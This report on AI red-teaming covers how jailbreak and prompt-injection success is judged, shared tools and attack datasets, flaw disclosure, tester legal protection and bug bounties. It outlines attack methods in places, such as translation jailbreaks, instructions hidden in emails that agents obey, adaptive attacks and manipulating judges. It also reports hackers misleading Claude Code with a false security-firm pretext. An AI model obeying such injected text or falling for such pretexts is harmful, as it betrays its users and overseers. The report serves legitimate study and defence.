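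Nguyen and colleagues used all three kinds of judge on eight attack methods and three open-weight models. One method translates a request into a language the model has seen little of, then translates the answer back. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model. It ranked first of the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which would not help an attacker.

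The language model found successes in 37.3% of cases for the fictional method, while the trained classifier found none, so the language model was not always the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not have human labels for individual answers, so they cannot say which judge was right each time. Two more recent judges also disagreed in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Their success rates for the same models differed by about 30%.

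A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it detects 90% of the real successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it detects 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%. The leaderboard would therefore show a gap of 14 percentage points between two equally safe models. This can happen in practice because one model may behave in a way that the judge tends to misclassify. Another research team found that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

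Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who collects 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in a popular method that tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. The study compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

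That result understates accuracy on a full set of answers. To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the difficult cases that remain determine whether a reported success is real. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request and reducing the reported rate by the judge's known share of false alarms. For example, if people confirm only half of a judge's successes, a reported rate of 40% becomes 20%.

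The human labellers in that study counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it gave higher scores to specific, convincing answers. A vague answer that tried to comply could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other without either judge making a mistake.

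Contests add human appeals, as in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where experts from government institutes ruled on disputed attacks. Appeals mainly correct wrongful rejections, because participants have little reason to dispute a success they did not deserve. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers partly dealt with wrongly accepted attacks afterwards by applying a stricter automated judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark. To catch false successes during a contest, an organiser would also have to check a random sample of accepted attacks.

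Attackers may also try to influence the judge, since an attack can manipulate a language model that reads it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers removed the attacker's text from transcripts before giving them to the judge.

### Shared vocabularies and tools

Teams that cannot yet compare success rates can at least describe their findings in the same terms. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that gives each technique for attacking AI systems a number and a description. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models and another for AI agents. ATLAS mostly describes what an attacker does, while the OWASP lists describe what can go wrong in a product, such as a leak of private data.

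The two vocabularies classify some attacks differently. ATLAS has separate entries for jailbreaking and prompt injection, while the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language models treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Even a shared label doesn't indicate how often an attack works.

Open tools standardise more of the procedure. The scanner garak, maintained by NVIDIA, sends known attacks to a model and uses matching detectors to decide whether they worked. Microsoft's PyRIT helps testers build attacks, including long conversations, and stores the prompts, answers and scores. UK AISI's Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a procedure for the model to follow and a scorer, so a team can replace one part and keep the others.

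With any of these tools, a team can share its code and settings so that others can repeat the test. But users still choose the judge and the number of attempts, so results from two teams that both report using Inspect may not be comparable.

### Whether to set a standard now

Government testers have begun to write common guidance, but it does not yet cover red-teaming. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises third-party evaluators on tests that a program can grade. The guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, even when automated, and leaves out tests of agents. The network says it may address these subjects later.

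Some of the advice would suit red-teaming anyway. The guidance calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. In red-teaming, that would mean a common judge and a free choice of attacks. The network also tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily, as happened in Singapore's second challenge.

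Other documents cover parts of the subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible but does not specify how to run them. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks for jailbreak research, supply common requests and ways of judging the answers. Neither the code nor the benchmarks give two teams of human red-teamers a complete set of shared rules. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have started work on a red-teaming document within their series on testing AI.

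An early standard might narrow the search, because every team would miss whatever the shared instructions left out. Developers could also train their models to pass the known test. The instruction study gives some support to the first concern, since naming a more specific target reduced successful attacks for two of the three kinds of harm. But it increased them for psychological harm, and a success rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attackers found. Nobody has tested whether a common standard makes a community's findings less varied.

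A reporting standard would carry much less of this risk. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of success, the version of the judge, the number of responses and the stopping rule. They also ask for a baseline of unmodified requests with the same number of responses, and for success rates at several numbers of attempts. These rules would make an exercise more expensive, especially for volunteers who pay for their own access, but testers could still look wherever they liked.

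## Shared attack data and who may see it

Contests and exercises produce large collections of attacks. Developers can train defences on them, and researchers can use them to test models that were not included. Criminals could use the same attacks against products already on sale, so organisers have to decide which attacks to keep, how to describe them and who may read them.

### From submission to dataset

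In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a participant might hide an instruction in an email that an AI assistant then obeys. The organisers' software first removes exact copies of such attacks, which it finds by reducing each attack to a short code called a hash. Many near-copies can remain. In SaTML's 2024 contest, 5,461 successful conversations opened with only 1,548 different first messages.

The attack must also have succeeded, which in the Arena meant satisfying the judges once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks on the models on which the attacks had originally succeeded, those against Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. Some of the rest had presumably succeeded by luck. Running every attack ten times would show which are reliable, but would take ten times as much computing.

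The Arena's sampling limit of nine attacks per model in each scenario reduced the weight of the easiest targets. Attacks on those models still made up most of the collection, because the strongest models had too few successful attacks to reach that limit. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 were on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5. Fewer than a quarter were on Claude or GPT models. A model can therefore score well on the whole set mainly by resisting attacks that worked on weak models. A separate score for the attacks that succeeded against strong models would be more informative.

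Most of the collection also comes from a small number of people. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and of the successes, so the collection largely reflects how those 50 people think.

Labels make the collection searchable. A language model described the strategies in each submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and the researchers used another model to help reduce the clusters to 27 named strategies. They then labelled every attempt using this list. The labels let a reader compare the success rates of different kinds of attack without seeing the full text. But some participants used one strategy repeatedly, and Dziemian and colleagues kept the repeats because they saw no right way to remove them. A strategy's success rate may therefore partly reflect the skill of the few people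 who favoured it.

### Tiered release in the Arena

The organisers gave different groups different parts of the data. Anyone can download the test environment, including its scenarios and judges, and try new attacks on any model. The public also gets 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B but not on any closed model. Developers that partnered in the contest receive all the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI receive everything, and CAISI intends to use the data to improve its tests and advise on future contests.

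Dziemian explains that developers need the data to train defences, while the attacks they do not receive remain useful for testing those defences later. Anthropic would receive 1,294 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks, made up of 337 that had succeeded against its own models and 957 that had succeeded against open-weight ones. It would not see the rest, which is just over half of the total.

A developer that trains on its share of the attacks may also be training on close variants of the half it has not seen. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of very similar attacks, each of which worked on at least five models, and four of the groups came from one participant each. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on the external Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Readers could give that result more weight if they had a separate score for attacks the company had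 never received.

Tiered release also makes it harder for developers to fix vulnerabilities. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also tended to work on other models, but under the organisers' rules OpenAI receives such an attack only if a participant also used it successfully against an OpenAI or open-weight model. Withholding attacks keeps the benchmark useful for testing, but other developers then miss some of the ones they most need to defend against.

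The organisers chose the 95 public attacks because they fail on closed models, so they are nearly useless to a small company whose product runs on one. They may also be a little less safe to release than they look, since the organisers ran each attack only once on each model. If runs are independent, an attack that works one time in twenty on each of the ten closed models in the test still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing on all ten and qualifying for release.

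### What an outsider can reproduce

The organisers of the earlier Agent Red Teaming Challenge built their larger benchmark from up to five attacks for each model in each scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. They collected 4,700 because participants had found many successful attacks for nearly every combination of model and scenario.

Their plans for releasing it are less clear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* promises to publish the test cases, but also plans a private leaderboard, regularly updated from new contests, to prevent misuse and stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. If the published test cases include the attacks, outsiders can rerun most of the experiment. If they include only the scenarios, outsiders can do little more than the Arena's public kit already allows. Either way, outsiders cannot repeat the tests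 on the seven models that Gray Swan left anonymous.

The organisers of LLMail-Inject published much more. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes the release of the contest platform and 208,095 attack prompts from 839 participants.

| Collection | What an unaffiliated researcher can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Try new attacks in the same scenarios, with the same judges | Recalculate the published success rates or transfer results |
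| Agent Red Teaming benchmark | Rerun attacks on the named models, if the release includes them | Repeat the tests on the anonymous models |
| *LLMail-Inject* | Recount the attacks, check for duplicates, and train or test a defence | Be sure that a newer model has not trained on the attacks |

Researchers with complete data may still be unable to repeat a result, because they can lose access to the models. One academic interviewed for a study of dataset builders said OpenAI had cut off their laboratory's access during a red-teaming project.

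### Why fixed attack sets lose value

Early collections, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench (both 2024), were mostly open, and JailbreakBench shared the attacks as well as the requests. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks still publish their prompts and judges, which lets any laboratory repeat a test but also lets developers train models on the published material.

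*GuardNet* (2026) describes an attack detector that earned a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but caught none of the 200 JailbreakBench items it had not seen. *GuardNet* takes this as evidence that the detector had memorised public examples. The change of test may explain part of the drop, because JailbreakBench's items are plain requests, and a detector built to spot injected instructions might ignore them.

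*SoK* (2026), a study of how well models resist jailbreaks, offers evidence on the other side. Its researchers trained two older models on HarmBench to see whether exposure to the test could explain newer models' better scores. Attacks still succeeded 32.1% of the time against the older models, compared with 19.8% for the best newer ones. The newer models also kept most of their advantage on a fresh dataset, where it was 36.0%, compared with 40.2% on HarmBench. *SoK* describes both older models as released before HarmBench, but one, Qwen2.5, came out several months after it. The error barely weakens the argument, because any earlier exposure to HarmBench would have helped the older model. Leaked test items therefore probably explain only a small part of the recent progress on HarmBench.

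Hiding the items may not be enough, however. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that training on a benchmark's format could improve a model's score even if the model never sees the items. This is a hypothesis, but it applies to the Arena, where the attacks are mostly secret and the scenarios and judges are public. A developer could train a model on thousands of its own attacks for those 41 scenarios, and the model could end up safer in them than elsewhere.

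Models also change, and an attack written for one version may fail on the next even if the next is still vulnerable. CAISI showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Its staff tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open test of prompt injection against agents, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so they were not specific to the office.

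Attackers adapt to defences in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their designers' own tests. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* describes how datasets for detecting network intruders, dating from the early 1990s, became obsolete within two years, yet security researchers went on using them for more than a decade. Old datasets are convenient, and researchers need earlier results to compare their own with.

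An old attack set is still useful for checking whether faults have returned. If a published attack from last year works on this year's model, the developer has clearly missed something, but if it fails, the developer has learned very little about what a determined person could do today.

### What dataset builders leave out

A collection can also be incomplete from the start. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, of whom 12 had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science.

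Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, aimed at finding as many failures as possible. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this view left out the setting in which someone uses a model, the course of a longer conversation, and who might get hurt. Nineteen studied only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Most assessed risk for people in general, without considering how it might differ for a child or an older adult. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on a red-teaming project.

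Two examples from the interviews show why these omissions matter. One researcher asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight. In English, the model warned harshly that it would ruin their vision, while in Chinese it told them not to worry and to carry on. Another researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between their home country and the country where they worked. A dataset with a single "harmful" column cannot record that the label may depend on the country.

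Researchers who reuse a dataset also inherit its builders' decisions. Several interviewees took their categories of harm from the dataset they had borrowed, and few questioned them. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made comparison fair but also repeated any gaps in the data. Another found that many of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, were rewordings of one another. Some interviewees corrected the data they borrowed. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its builders had labelled them.

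Only three of the study's interviewees worked in industry, and the researchers excluded people who worked on security exploits or code, so the study offers little evidence about company teams or contests that attack agents. They also did not measure how many harms the datasets missed. The researchers specialise in how people use computers, and their recommendations would give that field a larger role. But the count of 19 out of 22 does not depend on anyone's interpretation, and some failures appear only after several messages.

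Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building tests around particular communities, letting subject experts define the risks, and judging whole conversations. Singapore's first challenge partly followed the first two, since its invited experts chose which prejudices to test. More simply, every dataset could state whose risks it covers and in what setting, so that people who reuse it can see what it leaves out.

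### Openness and misuse

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it, then published the improved version. The researcher who rejected HarmBench's copyright labels could do so only because he could read them. When a company keeps a collection secret, only its own staff can find such errors, and outsiders have to trust that they did. Open data also helps people with no connections, such as a doctoral student with a new defence or a small firm that sells an email assistant.

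The main argument for secrecy is that attacks can transfer to other targets. Anyone who obtained one of the Arena's most widely effective attacks could adapt it by changing a few words, and a developer cannot quickly repair every product that runs on its models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe these attacks only in outline. But their paper prints shortened examples of many strategies, so a skilled reader can still learn a good deal from it.

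The danger of publishing an attack depends on what it does and which models it works on. Organisers can safely publish a prompt that makes a model repeat a harmless phrase, or one that works only on an obsolete model. Publishing a reliable way to make current agents send private files to a stranger requires more caution. The organisers of SaTML's 2024 contest published all 137,063 recorded conversations, though they acknowledged that the data might help people develop stronger attacks. The targets were chatbots guarding a made-up secret, so anyone who copied an attack would have gained little directly.

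Organisers can delay publication as a compromise between full release and full secrecy. A fixed delay, such as the 30 days in the 2025 challenge, improves safety only if developers use it to fix their models. A recurring contest could instead withhold each round's attacks until they stop working on current models, much as CASP's organisers withhold the true protein structures until the predictions are in. Some attacks might therefore never be published. The organisers would need to run each attack many times before releasing it, because an attack that fails once may still work on another attempt.

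Under vetted access, approved researchers can read the attacks if they agree not to share them. This suits universities, where an ethics board and an employer can vouch for the applicant, but it would exclude some capable people. The dataset builders in the interview study included an undergraduate and a high-school student. Every approved reader also makes a leak more likely, and nobody can recall a file once it has been copied.

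Organisers can also keep the attacks private and run them for outsiders. Gray Swan offers to do this on request with the full Arena benchmark. A researcher could submit a model or a defence and receive a score without seeing the attacks. This protects the data better than vetting does, but the researcher cannot check whether the judge was right. Someone could also tune a defence to the hidden attacks by submitting many slightly different versions, so the host has to limit the number of submissions.

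Because Gray Swan also sells testing to developers, an independent check would make these scores more credible. UK AISI and CAISI hold the same data, and either could rerun a sample of the results. The host could also give researchers a score for each scenario and transcripts with the attacker's text removed. The Arena's organisers already prepare such transcripts for their automated judge. With them, a researcher could see what the agent did and dispute a wrong verdict without learning how to repeat the attack.

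## Reporting flaws and legal protection for testers

A red-teamer who finds a flaw must figure out who can fix it, convince them it is real, and avoid being punished for looking. Software security has established routines for this, including CERT's coordination and the CVE list. AI companies have copied parts of them, but the routines work less well when a flaw appears only sometimes and several companies share responsibility for it.

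### From report to publication

Suppose a volunteer discovers that the library's AI assistant gives away the ending of a detective novel when a reader asks for a bedtime story with its characters. The assistant runs on Heron, a model from an invented developer called Alder. A bookshop and a film-streaming service have also built assistants on Heron, and all three organisations forbid spoilers.

The volunteer sends the request 60 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets the ending 12 times. She then tries the other two products. The bookshop's assistant reveals the ending once in 60 attempts, and the streaming service's assistant never does. She reports the flaw to the library, whose rule the assistant broke, and to Alder, and proposes to publish in 90 days.

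The library's staff check the report by repeating the test. If the true spoiler rate is 20%, staff who try only ten times have an 11% chance of seeing none, and might dismiss the report as a mistake. Alder's engineers send the same request directly to Heron, bypassing the library's software. The model still reveals the ending, so the weakness is at least partly in the model.

Alder now has to warn its other customers. It may have thousands and not know which of them forbid spoilers, and a warning to all of them would probably leak. OpenAI faced a similar question when it planned for a surge of software bugs found by AI. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Alder is in the maintainers' position. It knows its customers best, but it also has a commercial reason to tell as few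 of them as possible.

The library can add a filter for spoilers within a day, but the filter protects only one product. Alder needs weeks to retrain Heron, which could protect all three products, but only after each company switches to the new version.

The volunteer then repeats her 60 attempts on each of the library's and the bookshop's assistants and sees no spoilers. If the library's assistant still gave spoilers at its old rate of 20%, she would get this result less than once in 600,000 repeats of the test, so something has clearly improved. The result is only weak evidence of a repair at the bookshop, because the old rate there was one in 60 and an unchanged assistant would pass the same test 36% of the time. She also cannot tell whether the filter or the new model improved the library's assistant, since only the library can switch the filter off and check.

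After 90 days she publishes the failure rates, the versions she tested and what each company did. Other developers can then look for the same weakness in their own models. If the streaming service still uses the old model, she can leave out the exact wording of the request.

### What a useful report contains

Majumdar and colleagues recommend a standard template for flaw reports. A template helps the finder as well as the company, because it shows a newcomer what evidence to save. The volunteer's report might contain these fields:

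| Field | The volunteer's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address; wants public credit |
| System and version | Library assistant on Heron 2, with the dates of the tests |
| Conditions | Ordinary account, default settings, new conversation each time |
| Evidence | The exact request and all 60 answers |
| Expected behaviour | The library's published rule against revealing endings |
| Frequency | 12 failures in 60 attempts |
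| Judge | One person, who compared each answer with the last chapter |
| Harm | Spoiled novels; low severity, many readers |
| Other systems tested | Bookshop 1 in 60, streaming service 0 in 60 |
| Disclosure | Library and Alder told; publication proposed in 90 days |

Reports on ordinary software rarely need entries for how often a failure occurs and how it was judged. With AI systems, a company needs the first to tell a common failure from a rare one, and the second to know what to count when it retests. The list of people already told also matters, because without it a company may waste days forwarding the report to a supplier that already has it.

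### Rare failures, shared responsibility and uncertain repairs

Companies and testers have not agreed on how often a model must fail before the failure counts as a flaw. A model that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations will look safe in almost any manual test, but with a million such conversations a day, it would give that advice about 100 times. Any threshold therefore has to account for the harm and the number of users as well as the failure rate.

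Responsibility is also hard to settle. Alder can argue that the library should have filtered the answers, and the library can argue that it paid for a model that follows instructions. Testing helps somewhat, because a failure in both the bare model and several products points to the model maker, while a failure in a single product points to that product's instructions or tools. But the streaming service's clean result shows only that an application maker could prevent the spoiler, not that it had a duty to do so.

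Agents involve still more parties, because users can add "skills", packages that give an agent new abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on one marketplace, which found that more than a third had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. A tester who sees an agent misbehave may have to consider the skill's author and the marketplace as well as the companies behind the agent and the model.

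The hardest question is when a flaw counts as fixed. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI flaws without a patch, especially those in open-weight models, may need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. A longer period gives a company time to add other defences, but it also leaves users uninformed for longer, and the flaw may never be repaired. The volunteer and Alder could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing at the start on a test for whether the flaw is fixed. They might require a named version of Heron to produce no spoilers in 300 attempts across the original request and 20 rewordings. The volunteer would publish on the agreed date whether or not Heron had passed.

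Even when an ordinary patch can fix each flaw, the number of reports can overwhelm maintainers. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for bugs in open-source software, and by 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 to 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of the bugs, or about 12%. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and projects may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic. Still, a tool that reported flaws in AI models this quickly would soon require many more people to check and fix them.

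### A disclosure centre and the existing channels

The volunteer could test the bookshop's assistant only because she happened to know that it ran on Heron. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes disclosure centres that would remove the need for such luck. A finder would send one tagged report to a centre, which would pass it to everyone who subscribed to those tags. In Majumdar and colleagues' examples, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3" and government agencies subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". Alder and its three customers would subscribe to "Heron". The centre would work alongside standard report templates, rules of conduct for testers and legal protection for those who follow the rules.

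Majumdar and colleagues take the idea from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They give it only two paragraphs and do not discuss who would run the centre or pay for it. A centre would have to vet its subscribers, because a criminal could pose as a small company that builds on Heron and receive reports of flaws before anyone had fixed them. Sinha and colleagues would instead extend existing institutions such as CERT, which could use the same tags.

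Most current reporting channels belong to single companies. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. Anthropic handles outside researchers' reports under a responsible disclosure policy. A separate document, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. CERT takes reports of security flaws in AI products, and its parent institute set up an AI security response team in 2023. The AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database keep public records of failures, which helps researchers but does not give companies private notice before publication.

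OpenAI (2025) also assigns CVE numbers to flaws that outsiders find in its products. Its policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A stolen password fits that description, but a spoiler and most of the offensive or biased output that red-teamers look for do not. Many AI flaws therefore have no common number that different companies could use.

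Companies may also pay for a report without telling anyone else about the flaw. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid bounties for flaws in AI agents but were reluctant to publish advisories, the notices that tell customers about a flaw. The article attributes this to the lack of an established framework for disclosing them. A private payment rewards the finder and may lead to a fix, but customers on older versions do not learn that they need to update, and rival developers do not learn to look for the same weakness.

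### Account bans and American law

A tester's most immediate risk is losing an account. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, and the software that enforces them cannot detect why someone sent a harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided proprietary models partly for this reason. A ban also stops the tester from checking whether a flaw has been fixed. It hurts a volunteer more than a contractor, who can ask the client to restore access.

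Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a work database did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information for his job. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a system off limits, so the decision does not fully settle whether a tester who breaks a company's terms violates the Act.

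In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors. It also concerns security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may fall outside it.

Copyright law creates a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years and has long supported one for good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover studies of bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The office recommended against it because the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. That reasoning offers some reassurance to testers who only type prompts, but companies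 can still ban their accounts.

A volunteer who asks an assistant for a bedtime story faces little legal risk, because she is using it much as any other user would. The risk grows when a tester opens new accounts to evade a ban, accesses another person's data, or directs an agent at a website whose owner has not agreed to the test.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. Some companies already promised this for security research but kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, which made the promise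 less reliable for researchers whose results embarrassed the company.

The technical safe harbour dealt with account bans. Companies could let a university or another independent body approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an appeal to an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues wanted the protection to cover research on bias, misinformation and other harms, as well as security research.

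Companies have a serious reason to limit such promises, because attackers can pose as researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, the hackers had told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. A company that lifted its controls for anyone who claimed to be a tester would help attackers like these.

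This is a good argument against letting people exempt themselves, but a weaker one against the proposal, because both forms of the technical safe harbour include an independent check. The two forms are advance approval, which suits work with dangerous material such as requests about biological weapons, and an appeal, which suits a volunteer who loses an account over a few hundred requests for spoilers. Neither would force a company to restore access for someone who had used a flaw to steal.

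Company policies now give testers some legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat security research that follows their disclosure rules as authorised. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's safety bounty follows the same rules as its security bounty, with several additions. But a bounty's legal protection usually covers only testing within its scope, so a tester who studies an excluded failure may lose both that protection and the chance of payment. Companies could instead protect all good-faith testing and pay only for the findings they most want.

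Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to models that could pose large-scale risks. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, over the testing or the publication of its results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

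That deadline is about six weeks, close to CERT's default of 45 days. A company may ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk. The main gap is that the promise covers only evaluators whom a company has given access under the code, so a volunteer with an ordinary account cannot count on it. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### What bug bounties pay for

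A bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reports of flaws, tells outsiders which failures a company most wants to hear about. OpenAI's two programmes divide them roughly as follows:

| Failure | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A software bug exposes other people's ChatGPT conversations | Security bounty |
| Text on a web page makes an agent leak its user's data | Safety bounty |
| An agent carries out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale | Safety bounty |
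| A model uses rude language after a jailbreak | Excluded |
| A model gives forbidden information that any search engine would find | Excluded |
| Another flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy | Case by case |

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, so its staff don't have to review thousands of trivial reports. It also occasionally runs separate programmes that researchers must apply to join. In 2025, for example, it offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got past its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry.

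The case-by-case category requires "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which excludes some of the most important failures. The Singaporean participant who got a model to give three prisoners stereotyped ethnic names found a real bias, but nobody could remove it with one specific change. A chatbot that encourages an unhealthy diet over several weeks would pose the same problem. The rule makes sense for a team that has to close reports, but it leaves academics and public exercises to deal with harms that have no easy remedy.

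The rewards also favour software flaws. When the safety bounty launched, Quinn reported for the news site Digit that its maximum was $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the security bounty. OpenAI raised the security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones can still earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

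Some of OpenAI's new bounty rules respond to familiar problems. The company now multiplies the payment for a high-quality report, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows its effects, which saves engineers work. It also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features. A five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses in the higher tiers, which should keep experienced researchers but offers less to a newcomer with one unusual idea.

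OpenAI applied the higher ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and agreed to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. The back pay is sensible because researchers who expected an increase would otherwise have had a reason to delay reporting their findings, leaving users exposed.

A freelance tester who compares the two programmes has a strong financial reason to look for software bugs. Paying more for those bugs may be right if they put more people at risk, and some combine with model failures to do greater harm. But the number of reports OpenAI receives about each kind of flaw will depend partly on what it pays for them, so it cannot safely treat a shortage of safety reports as evidence that its models are safe.

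### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed that the limits of permitted testing remain uncertain even when a company has invited it. Cathedral is a security start-up founded earlier that year by four former Department of Government Efficiency staff. On 26 October the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral did this under Anthropic's bug bounty, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

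The agents reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models by exploiting flaws in other suppliers' commercial software, which Anthropic and many other companies use for tasks such as sales and administration. They did not break into Claude. Cathedral's draft report presented the breach as a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. It also said that Cathedral had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

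Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This is compatible with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if Cathedral counted from when the agents turned to the suppliers' products. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

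Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the bounty's rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. The last charge is serious if true, because a company needs a full account of an intrusion to close every way in and to know whose data the intruder saw. Chowdhary notes that neither side's account has been independently confirmed. A neutral reviewer could check them by comparing both sides' logs.

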